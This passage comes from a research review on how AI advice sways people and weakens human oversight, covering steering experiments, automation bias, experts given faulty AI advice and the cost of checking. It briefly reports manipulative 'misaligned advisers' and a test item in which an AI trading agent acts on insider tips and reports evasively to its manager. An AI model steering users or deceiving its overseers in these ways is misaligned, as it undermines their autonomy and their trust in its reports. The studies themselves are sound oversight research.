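influence = *a* − (1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − 1 = 2 × agreement − 1.

With agreement at 0.86, influence is 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72. If no participant chose an option just because the agent leaned against it, then the coin flip that set the agent's lean determined 72 of every 100 decisions. In those 72, the participant would have chosen the other option if the coin had landed the other way. In the remaining 28, the participant ignored the agent's lean but matched it half the time by chance, which brings total agreement to 72 + 14 = 86.

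KIberblick reports that the agent stated its side before the participant did in 77% of decisions. It compares this to anchoring, the tendency of a first number or proposal to pull later judgments towards it. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Even among participants who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed. That was 53 percentage points more than when it agreed, so about 7% would have switched anyway. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference.

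#### The final recommendation

The coin flip for the recommendation had much less effect. Participants were 17 points more likely to recommend extending the service when the agent favoured extending it than when it favoured ending it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could lead people to make recommendations that contradicted their own estimates. That effect was 23 points, also not significant (p = 0.110). With one recommendation from each of 50 people, the trial was too small to measure effects of this size precisely. Participants may have resisted the agent when making their recommendations, or the trial may have missed a real effect.

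Even if they did resist, it may not have mattered much. The four earlier leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. One would expect this from influence over premises. Once an analyst has chosen what to measure, which farms to cover and how to weight them, the estimate falls above or below the board's threshold, and the recommendation mostly follows from that. An overseer who watched only for pressure on the final recommendation would have missed most of the influence.

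The prediction is an exploratory result, meaning the researchers did not commit to it in advance. They did register a plan for their main analyses, which stops researchers from choosing whichever calculation gives the best result. But they did so after the first 17 participants had started, so in principle they could have seen some of the data. That can hardly explain an effect of 72 points, but it is a stronger reason for caution about the smaller and exploratory results.

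The trial has other limits. The agent was instructed to argue for one side, whereas an ordinary agent might present the case for both without being asked, though it has leanings too. Participants worked on a single task with made-up data. They knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. An agronomist with twenty years' experience might have had firmer views on how to measure a harvest.

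#### The analysts who worked without AI

A small number of analysts did the task without the agent. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI, and that these analysts took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. The 55% is a rough figure because the group was so small, but the gap is still very large, and any cooperative concerned about its money would prefer the analysts with the agent.

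This is strong evidence for the opposing view, that relying on a capable system usually leads to fewer mistakes. It is compatible with the 72-point effect because the two findings concern different parts of the work. The agent helped people avoid coding errors, which are wrong no matter who makes them. The choice between yield per hectare and yield per dollar depends on what the cooperative values, and on that choice the agent mostly replaced the analyst's preference with the result of a coin flip. A reviewer who checked the finished reports for errors would have approved nearly all of them without learning who had made the choices.

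### Persuasion and deference

An adviser who changes someone's mind with a good argument takes nothing away from them, since people consult advisers for that purpose. It therefore matters whether the participants in these experiments were persuaded or simply deferred. A person who is persuaded responds to the reasons given and would not have been convinced by worse ones, while a person who defers follows the adviser's preference and would have done so for almost any reasons, or none.

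Someone who weighs an AI assistant's arguments has a chance of noticing a bad one, but someone who defers to the assistant will approve bad recommendations as readily as good ones. When people defer, a high rate of agreement is therefore a warning sign for oversight, even if every recommendation so far has been sound.

To separate deference from persuasion, an experimenter would have to vary the reasons independently of the recommendation. All participants would get the same recommendation, but one group would get it with strong reasons, another with weak reasons, and a third with none. If all three groups shifted equally far toward the recommendation, they were deferring, whereas if only the group given strong reasons shifted, they were being persuaded.

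None of the experiments above does all of this, though some come closer than others. In the hiring experiment, the candidates were equally qualified, so participants had no good reason to favour one racial group, and a shift towards the group the AI favoured looks like deference. Participants may have assumed that the AI had detected something in the CVs that they had missed, which is a reasonable assumption about a good adviser but is still deference.

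Because Sabour and colleagues designed their misaligned advisers to promote worse options, they can rule out that good reasons persuaded participants, but not that bad reasons did. A participant who believed a false claim about a fitness tracker, for example, may have weighed the argument carefully and chosen badly because the claim was false.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of reasons, because one group in their experiment got the arguments without the autocomplete. The tool's extra influence cannot be due to the arguments alone, but it does not look like ordinary deference either, since participants were finishing sentences rather than accepting a recommendation, and their opinions followed those sentences. The purchase experiment from San Diego doesn't help separate the two explanations, because readers of a summary have no adviser to defer to, only a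 different account of the product.

The Anthropic trial is the hardest to interpret. The agent always made an honest case for a defensible option, so participants who were persuaded did nothing wrong. Many later repeated its arguments, which suggests they had at least absorbed them. Those who neither took a side nor asked about alternatives seem more likely to have deferred, although they may have been convinced without saying so. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or went along. A version of the trial in which the agent stated its preference without giving reasons would help answer that question.

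Honest arguments for yield per hectare and honest arguments for yield per unit of cost each convinced most of the analysts who heard them. If each set of arguments persuades people who hear only that set, then choosing which set to present comes close to choosing the outcome, even if every analyst is persuaded. Judges hear both parties for much the same reason. The analysts could have asked for the other side but often did not.

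*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates decisions from reasons more cleanly. The researchers gave each participant three AI advisers built from that participant's own values. One adviser gave the decision those values favoured, with matching reasons. Another gave the same decision for reasons the participant did not share, and the third gave reasons the participant shared but reached a different decision. After eight everyday dilemmas, participants chose which adviser they would rather have give advice, draft a message or act on their behalf. Their choices can show whether people care about an adviser's reasoning or only its decisions. The study measures whom people would trust, but not whether the advice changed their minds.

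### Whether people notice the influence

In written explanations of their choices after the Anthropic trial, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they had not forgotten what happened. Those who had chosen what the agent favored every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

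The 85% who did not mention the agent may still have been aware of its influence. The researchers asked people to justify their choices, and analysts normally justify a method by its merits, without saying who suggested it. Someone who learned about difference-in-differences from a textbook would not name the textbook either. The explanations are therefore weak evidence of what people noticed, but better evidence of what a later reader can learn, because a manager who received them would usually have been unable to tell that the arguments came from the agent.

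The autocomplete experiments support the stronger claim more directly, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked people about the influence, and most did not recognise it. Sabour and colleagues asked participants to rate how helpful their adviser had been. For emotional dilemmas, 86.5% called one of the misaligned advisers helpful and 75.6% the other, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one. For financial choices, the figures were 86.8% and 78.9%, compared with 97.5%. Participants noticed some difference, but far too little for a company to identify a misaligned assistant from its customer ratings.

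People were bad at recognising what influenced their decisions long before AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listing price swayed the estate agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, as much as it swayed the students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgment. Experience may therefore make people better at explaining their decisions without making them better at recognising what influenced them.

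Organisations learn little about a tool's influence by asking its users whether it influenced them. The Home Office officials who told interviewers that the asylum summaries had not influenced them may have been right, but people in these experiments gave similar answers when the influence was large. Turner makes the same point about asking analysts to declare how much they relied on AI.

People notice some effects of writing with AI. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy users, whose essays tended to be neutral, were significantly more likely to say that the result was less creative and not in their own voice. A change in voice is easier to detect than a change in argument, because writers know how their own sentences usually sound but can't compare the essay with the one they would have written without AI.

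## Automation complacency and automation bias

People may fail to correct a machine's mistake because they didn't look for mistakes, or because they looked but gave the machine's answer too much weight. Psychologists who studied pilots and control-room operators called the first automation complacency and the second automation bias.

People are complacent when they monitor an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. They show automation bias when they use the system's cue as a shortcut instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves. This bias leads to errors of omission, in which people miss something because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they act on a wrong cue.

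Suppose a property manager has an AI tool that sorts 200 emails a day into "urgent" and "can wait". At first she skims the second folder every evening. After the tool goes three months without a mistake, she stops, and a tenant's report of a gas smell goes unread overnight. This is complacency, because skimming took five minutes and a single miss could be deadly. On another evening she does check the folder and sees a message headed "boiler again", but she assumes it is routine because the tool didn't flag it, and ignores it. This is an error of omission. If the tool marks an invoice "urgent, pay today" and she pays it even though the address is not the one her plumber uses, she makes an error of commission.

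Some researchers think complacency and bias have different causes, while others trace both to the same lapses of attention, according to *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a manager who never opens the folder needs a reason to open it, while one who opens it and sees nothing wrong needs a better way to judge its contents.

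Complacency is also harder to prove, because it implies a standard for how much checking is enough. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how operators monitor machines, argued in 2000 that a missed fault does not by itself prove complacency, because someone who checks a reliable machine at sensible intervals will still miss some faults.

### Experiments with cockpit automation

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers ran a simplified flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The volunteers had to catch any faults the system missed. For some volunteers, the system caught either 88% or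 56% of faults throughout. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, volunteers using a system with constant reliability caught about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about four-fifths among those whose system's reliability kept changing. Volunteers did about as badly when the system consistently caught 56% of faults as when it consistently caught 88%, so its predictability dulled their attention more than its quality did. Other volunteers, who had only the gauges to watch, caught nearly all the missed faults, which suggests that complacency depends on having something else to do.

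In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, but the instruments were always right, and the students knew this. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When its recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time.

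In both experiments, people would have done better without the machine in the cases where it failed. Whether to automate also depends on how people perform when the machine works. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues compared performance in both situations. They ranked systems by how much of the work the automation did, from acquiring information to carrying out a decision. With more automation, people did better at routine work and, less consistently, found it less demanding. But they did worse when the automation failed, and they had a poorer grasp of what was going on.

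The harm was most likely when a system selected actions as well as analysing information. AI assistants' summaries may be less safe, compared with their recommendations, than this result suggests. Operators in such experiments could usually still see the raw readings next to the automated analysis, but someone who reads a summary instead of a 50-page transcript has nothing to compare it with.

#### The attention account

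In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered one explanation for both complacency and bias. People with several tasks attend to whichever seems to need it, and a machine that is nearly always right seems to need little attention. On most days nothing goes wrong, so neglecting the machine has no visible consequence and they check it even less the next day. If they notice a failure, they watch the machine more closely for a while. But the less they check, the more failures they miss, and a failure they miss doesn't prompt them to check more.

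This explains why the volunteers with a changing system stayed alert, since the changes gave them reasons to keep looking. It also fits another of Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusions, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), that people skip independent checks most when under heavy mental load. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither practice nor simple instructions removed them.

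In some experiments, people opened the display that contradicted the machine's advice and followed the advice anyway, apparently without taking in what they had seen. So a log showing that an official opened a transcript does not prove that the official checked the summary against it.

The account also adds to premise 3 of the argument that reliance weakens oversight, which attributes the decline mainly to lost skill. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, an overseer who has lost no skill may still catch fewer mistakes after a year without obvious failures. This decline should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, because a single alarming failure can restore attention.

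### Experts with faulty AI advice

The students in the flight simulator were amateurs, but more recent experiments give wrong advice to people who know the subject, some of whom also know how language models fail.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors were given unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's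 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice, so if the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the drop in those cases was about twice as large.

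The trial shows that the doctors' training did not make them immune to automation bias. It does not show how much harm the wrong advice did, because every doctor had ChatGPT and there was no comparison group working without it. A doctor who gets a wrong answer instead of a right one loses a useful hint and may also adopt the mistake, but only adopting the mistake is automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by the same team, tested a possible remedy on 72 doctors.

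In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate without AI help what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The percentage matters because one common genetic test is reliable only if at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was real, and its estimates were highly accurate for about half the images and far off for many of the others.

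In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert's estimate moved across the 25% threshold to the system's side. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 cases as a 7% rate of automation bias, but that is a share of all the estimates made with AI. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert had been right and the system was wrong. However, some of the changes may have happened without AI, because people who estimate by eye seldom give exactly the same number twice. Someone who said 23% the first time might say 27% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

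The system also reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had only ten seconds per image. An assistant can therefore improve people's estimates on average and still lead them to abandon some correct decisions.

The averages also suggest that this happens because experts compromise between their own estimate and the system's. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55 and the system's 0.44. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the system's 40% would tend to settle on about 29%. Averaging is usually sensible when an adviser's judgment is independent and roughly as good as one's own, and Rosbach and colleagues cite research that recommends it. But if 20% was correct, the expert has approved a test that may miss a mutation.

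There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but time pressure made them more serious. The average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, because hurried experts moved closer to the system's figure.

#### What experience protects against

Experts with longer careers moved less towards the system's estimate in the pathology experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a similar pattern with much larger effects. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists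 and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Experience seems to help more against wrong cues than against missing ones. Romeo and Conti report that the inexperienced radiologists made more errors of commission, accepting a risk category that was too high, but that errors of omission were about as common at every level of experience. They also cite an experiment in which people found it harder to notice an AI's missed targets than its false alarms. An expert can evaluate a wrong cue and reject it, but has to find the problem unaided when the system gives no cue.

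Automated aids may even do more harm to the work of very skilled people. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who worked with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six is a small group, but the finding makes sense if these readers, unaided, found cancers that the software could not. The likely danger in an AI summary of an asylum interview is also a missing passage, so an official's long experience of asylum work may help less than expected.

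### Cognitive surrender

Qazi and colleagues could not separate the loss of AI's help from the harm it added because nobody in their trial worked without AI. Shaw and Nave (2026) included people who did in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. The experiments used short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

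In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a chatbot, also based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. People asked it about half the time. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot were also more confident, scoring 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without it, and getting more wrong answers did not significantly lower their confidence.

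Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while thinking through the rest. They infer surrender from the pattern of answers, since the experiment did not observe anyone's thinking. The third experiment tested whether money and feedback would change the pattern. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

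| Share of puzzles solved | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, the chatbot's right answers raised accuracy by 25 points and its wrong answers lowered it by 14. The harm from wrong answers therefore made up a little over a third of the 40-point gap between good and bad advice. Nobody has tested whether the gap for the doctors in Pakistan divides the same way, but if it does, bad advice lowered their accuracy by much less than the full gap.

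Incentives and feedback raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, and people also accepted slightly more of its right ones. Wrong answers still made people less accurate than they were when working alone, by 12 points without incentives and feedback and 19 points with them. The gap was larger with them because motivated people also did far better on their own. The comparison is rough, since each person in that experiment solved only one puzzle alone. Shaw and Nave also always combined the payment with the feedback, so nobody knows which of them mattered. If it was the feedback, the result would be hard to reproduce in many offices, where people seldom find out that a summary they relied on was wrong.

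The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Working alone, they solved 32.6% of the puzzles, compared with 46.9% for people without a limit. But they followed the chatbot's wrong answers no more often (72.3% versus 74.6%). In the pathology experiment, too, time pressure worsened results without making people adopt the machine's mistakes more often.

These results look less alarming when compared with how people did without the chatbot. Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people with access to it scored 5 to 7 points higher on average than people without it, except in the group with incentives and feedback, where it made almost no difference. The chatbot made mistakes that people are already inclined to make, and more than half of those working alone in the first experiment got the puzzles wrong, so some of the people who "surrendered" to a wrong answer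 would have given it anyway. An assistant that made less natural mistakes might do more harm, because people would not have made those mistakes themselves, or less harm, because the mistakes would look odd.

### Whether trust explains it

This may happen because people trust machines too much. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who said they trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often. But people might accept the same wrong answers from a colleague, so a fair test of this explanation has to keep the answer the same and change only its source.

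*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and gave the mark they thought it deserved. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark with simple arithmetic. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

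When teachers were shown a mark that was too harsh, a 5, they corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it. Their own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark when the 5 was attributed to a colleague and 1.6 points when it was attributed to an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22% of the average gap with the colleague label. The label made no significant difference when the mark was too lenient.

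A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off, so teachers on average corrected about half of a harsh error, whoever had made it. Most of the remaining error therefore came from people's tendency to stay close to a number already written down. The AI label added a little to this error, but only when the mark was harsh, whereas a general trust in machines should have affected lenient marks as well.

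Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark makes an AI grader seem competent and accountable, so teachers let it stand. They regard this explanation as only suggestive, because teachers rated the grader after giving their own mark. It is also somewhat at odds with their finding that teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one for both harsh and lenient marks, though by a smaller margin for harsh marks. Real grading is harder than reading a list of correct answers, and teachers who are tired or unsure might rely more on the AI or on their own judgment.

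The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested for data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions if a correction took extra work, and also if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Errors can get through even when people don't trust the AI too much, because someone might see that a label is wrong but not want to fill in another form.

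Romeo and Conti reach a similar conclusion from 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. Trust was a central influence on overreliance, but in one study that measured trust, it explained at most about a quarter of the variation in reliance on AI. Some groups relied on AI too much and others too little. Reliance also depended on how hard an output was to verify, people's mental workload and which information they saw first. In one of the studies, radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they still relied on it.

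Knowing about AI does not consistently protect people from relying on it too much. Romeo and Conti cite a study in which people with a moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more often than people who knew very little or a great deal, apparently because they overestimated their understanding. Goulas and colleagues also found that the AI label had a clear effect on the Greek teachers who were confident with technology. They detected no effect on the other teachers, although the difference between the two groups is uncertain.

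Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one, people in the Netherlands used an algorithm's scores to decide which teachers' contracts to end. They followed low scores selectively, acting on them more readily when the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than when it sounded Dutch. People who follow advice only when it agrees with a prejudice will overrule the algorithm fairly often, and an employer who counted how often they did so would wrongly conclude that the oversight was working.

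## Overreliance, underreliance and the cost of checking

Someone who checks an AI assistant's work can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Reducing one kind of mistake often increases the other. A manager who tells staff to question everything the assistant produces will probably get more corrections, but staff will also throw out more good answers.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
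|---|---|---|
| The person accepts | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| The person rejects | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Even a person who rightly rejects an answer may replace it with another wrong one.

Average accuracy does not distinguish these cases. Suppose two officials, Ann and Ben, each review 100 recommendations to grant or refuse a permit, and 80 of the recommendations are right. Ann accepts them all without checking, so she gets 80 decisions right. Ben overturns 15 of the 20 wrong ones but also 15 of the 80 right ones, so he gets 80 right too. If the assistant deteriorates until only 40 recommendations in 100 are right, and both officials overturn right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before, Ann gets 40 decisions right and Ben gets about 78.

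Some researchers ask people for an answer both before and after they see the AI's advice, to separate reliance from agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two such measures. The "switch fraction" is how often people change their first answer to the AI's, and the "weight of advice" is how far they move towards the AI's answer. Someone who guesses 20, sees the AI's 40 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of one half.

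The four cases assume that an answer is either right or wrong and that people either accept or reject it, but much of what assistants produce doesn't fit these assumptions. A draft report may contain ten sound paragraphs and one false figure, and its reader may rewrite two of the paragraphs and miss the figure. In Anthropic's trial with analysts, yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost were both defensible measures, so nobody could overrely on the agent in the sense of accepting a wrong answer, although the agent's lean toward one or the other determined most of the choices. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is harder to detect in life choices and ethical judgments, which have no benchmark, and may matter more there.

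### Human accuracy when the model is wrong

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) examined the cases separately on tasks that resemble overseeing AI. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online, on 3,957 items from eight datasets. For some items, participants judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously. Other items tested reasoning, facts or knowledge of other cultures.

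Three people judged each item without AI help, three others judged it with one kind of AI help, and three more with a second kind. Each group's most common answer counted as the human answer. In the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason, without showing which it ranked highest. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

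Shi and colleagues also recorded each model's own answer to every item, which let them calculate two rates. They write q₀ for human accuracy on items the model got wrong, and q₁ for human accuracy on items it got right. If m is the model's accuracy, then

human accuracy = (1 − m)q₀ + m·q₁.

Sonnet answered 65.3% of the items correctly. The figures below are for people working alone and people working with Sonnet's candidate answers. The two values of q₁ can be calculated from the other numbers in the paper.

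| | Share of items | Alone | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong (q₀) | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Model right (q₁) | 65.3% | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| All items | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The total barely moves because the two changes nearly cancel. Human accuracy fell by 16.1 points on the items Sonnet got wrong, which lowers the total by 0.347 × 16.1, or 5.6 points. It rose by 7.3 points on the items Sonnet got right, which raises the total by 0.653 × 7.3, or 4.8 points. A company that employs these people to catch the model's mistakes needs to know q₀, their accuracy on the items the model got wrong, which fell by more than two-fifths. If it looked only at the total, it would conclude that the help made almost no difference.

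The other kind of help had a similar effect. Human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items that Gemini got wrong and rose by 11.5 points on items that it got right, so overall accuracy increased to 64.5%. People also became worse at recognising unsafe plans for the household robot with either kind of help. They judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly without help, compared with 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions.

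In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips, then told its manager about the tips in a partly evasive report. The dataset's makers labelled the report not deceptive because it disclosed the role the tips played. All three people who worked alone agreed with that label. The three who saw candidate answers, with a case for each side, all chose "deceptive", but with less confidence than those who worked alone. Offering alternatives rarely helped elsewhere either. In the deception dataset this item came from, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

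Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, meaning they do not establish that the help caused the changes. They collected the three conditions in separate online studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the people who had help may have differed from those who did not. The advice on the screen could also differ from the model's recorded answer. On one set of factual questions, the Sonnet that gave the recorded answers could search the web but the version that helped people could not, and people's accuracy was 26.3 points lower with its help. This probably reduced the rise in q₁.

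The datasets were also unusually hard for AI, since the researchers kept only tasks on which a model scored below 70% in screening. The 35% error rate therefore doesn't show how often assistants are wrong in ordinary use. For one item in five, the "right" answer was the one preferred by the person in the original conversation, and the raters could not see most of that conversation. On one of these items, people with AI help rejected a reply because it mentioned a film for no apparent reason. The earlier conversation might have explained the mention, so it is hard to call their choice a mistake.

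### When people reject good advice

Researchers have studied underreliance for longer than they have studied overreliance on language models. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that statistical formulas could predict outcomes better than clinicians. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when they would do better to use it. Three years later, they reported that letting people modify an imperfect algorithm's output, even slightly, makes them more willing to use it.

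People can also undervalue an AI system without disliking it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid members of the public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. Next to each statement they saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true, which the researchers had adjusted so that, for example, statements marked 90% were true about nine times in ten.

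People were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as if they had copied the AI (73.3%), but whether they did better than the AI depended on how certain its estimate was. When the AI's estimate was completely uncertain, people were right 62% of the time, much better than chance. When it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to people's overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves. For example, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true.

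In the second stage, the researchers tested several ways of dividing the work with new participants.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without it | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

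AI advice made people more accurate, but letting the AI decide the cases in which it had high confidence improved accuracy more. It also reduced the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds, when they decided everything with the AI's probability, to about 20 seconds, counting the automated statements as zero. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

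Radiologists undervalued AI for a different reason. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, an interview by Krass (2025), Moehring, one of the economists behind the fact-checking experiment, described an earlier experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI system alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, yet on average they were no more accurate with its help. They judged the strength of their own evidence fairly well but gave the AI's assessments too little weight. They also treated those assessments as independent evidence, although they came from the same X-rays the radiologists were looking at. The AI's help improved their accuracy when its assessments were confident and reduced it when they were uncertain.

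These results seem to conflict with the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which people followed about four-fifths of a chatbot's wrong answers. One possible reason is that the fact-checkers and radiologists saw only a probability, while the chatbot explained its answers in fluent prose. People may well give too little weight to a bare probability and too much to a fluent explanation, but no experiment here compared the two directly. Moehring limits his conclusions to systems that classify cases, and says that the best use of a generative model is harder to define.

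#### Whether people and AI do better together

The best-known summary of older experiments, the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract in The Living Library. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Their performance fell on decision tasks, and they gained more on content creation tasks.

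A team of a person and an AI can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. MIT Sloan reports that teams did well where people outperformed the AI and badly where the AI outperformed people. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where AI alone was right 73% of the time and giving people the final say made the results worse.

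Most of these experiments predate the everyday use of language models, so their averages are now mainly of historical interest. More recent results suggest that accuracy depends heavily on how people and AI combine their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled diagnoses from doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. Doctors can contribute to such a pool without first seeing the AI's answer.

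Choosing between a person's answer and a model's is harder. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, someone who always knew which to pick would have been right on 78.0% of the items, almost 13 percentage points more than Sonnet alone. Across 260 combinations of datasets, helpers and measures of confidence, even the best selection rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the better single source.

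### When checking is worth its cost

None of this yet puts a price on the time that checking takes. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds and corrects the error, L the loss if the error goes through, and c the cost of the check. Checking an output pays only if

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a check costs $20 and finds half of all errors, and each uncaught error costs $1,000. The table compares an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 2% of the time.

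| | p = 10% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from one check | $50 | $10 |
| Cost of one check | $20 | $20 |
| Better policy | Check everything | Check nothing |
| Errors per 10,000 outputs | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors that go through | 500 | 200 |

Nobody checks the better assistant's outputs, yet fewer than half as many errors go through. This is the strongest case for relying on AI. An office that checked all 10,000 of its outputs would spend $200,000 to prevent $100,000 of losses.

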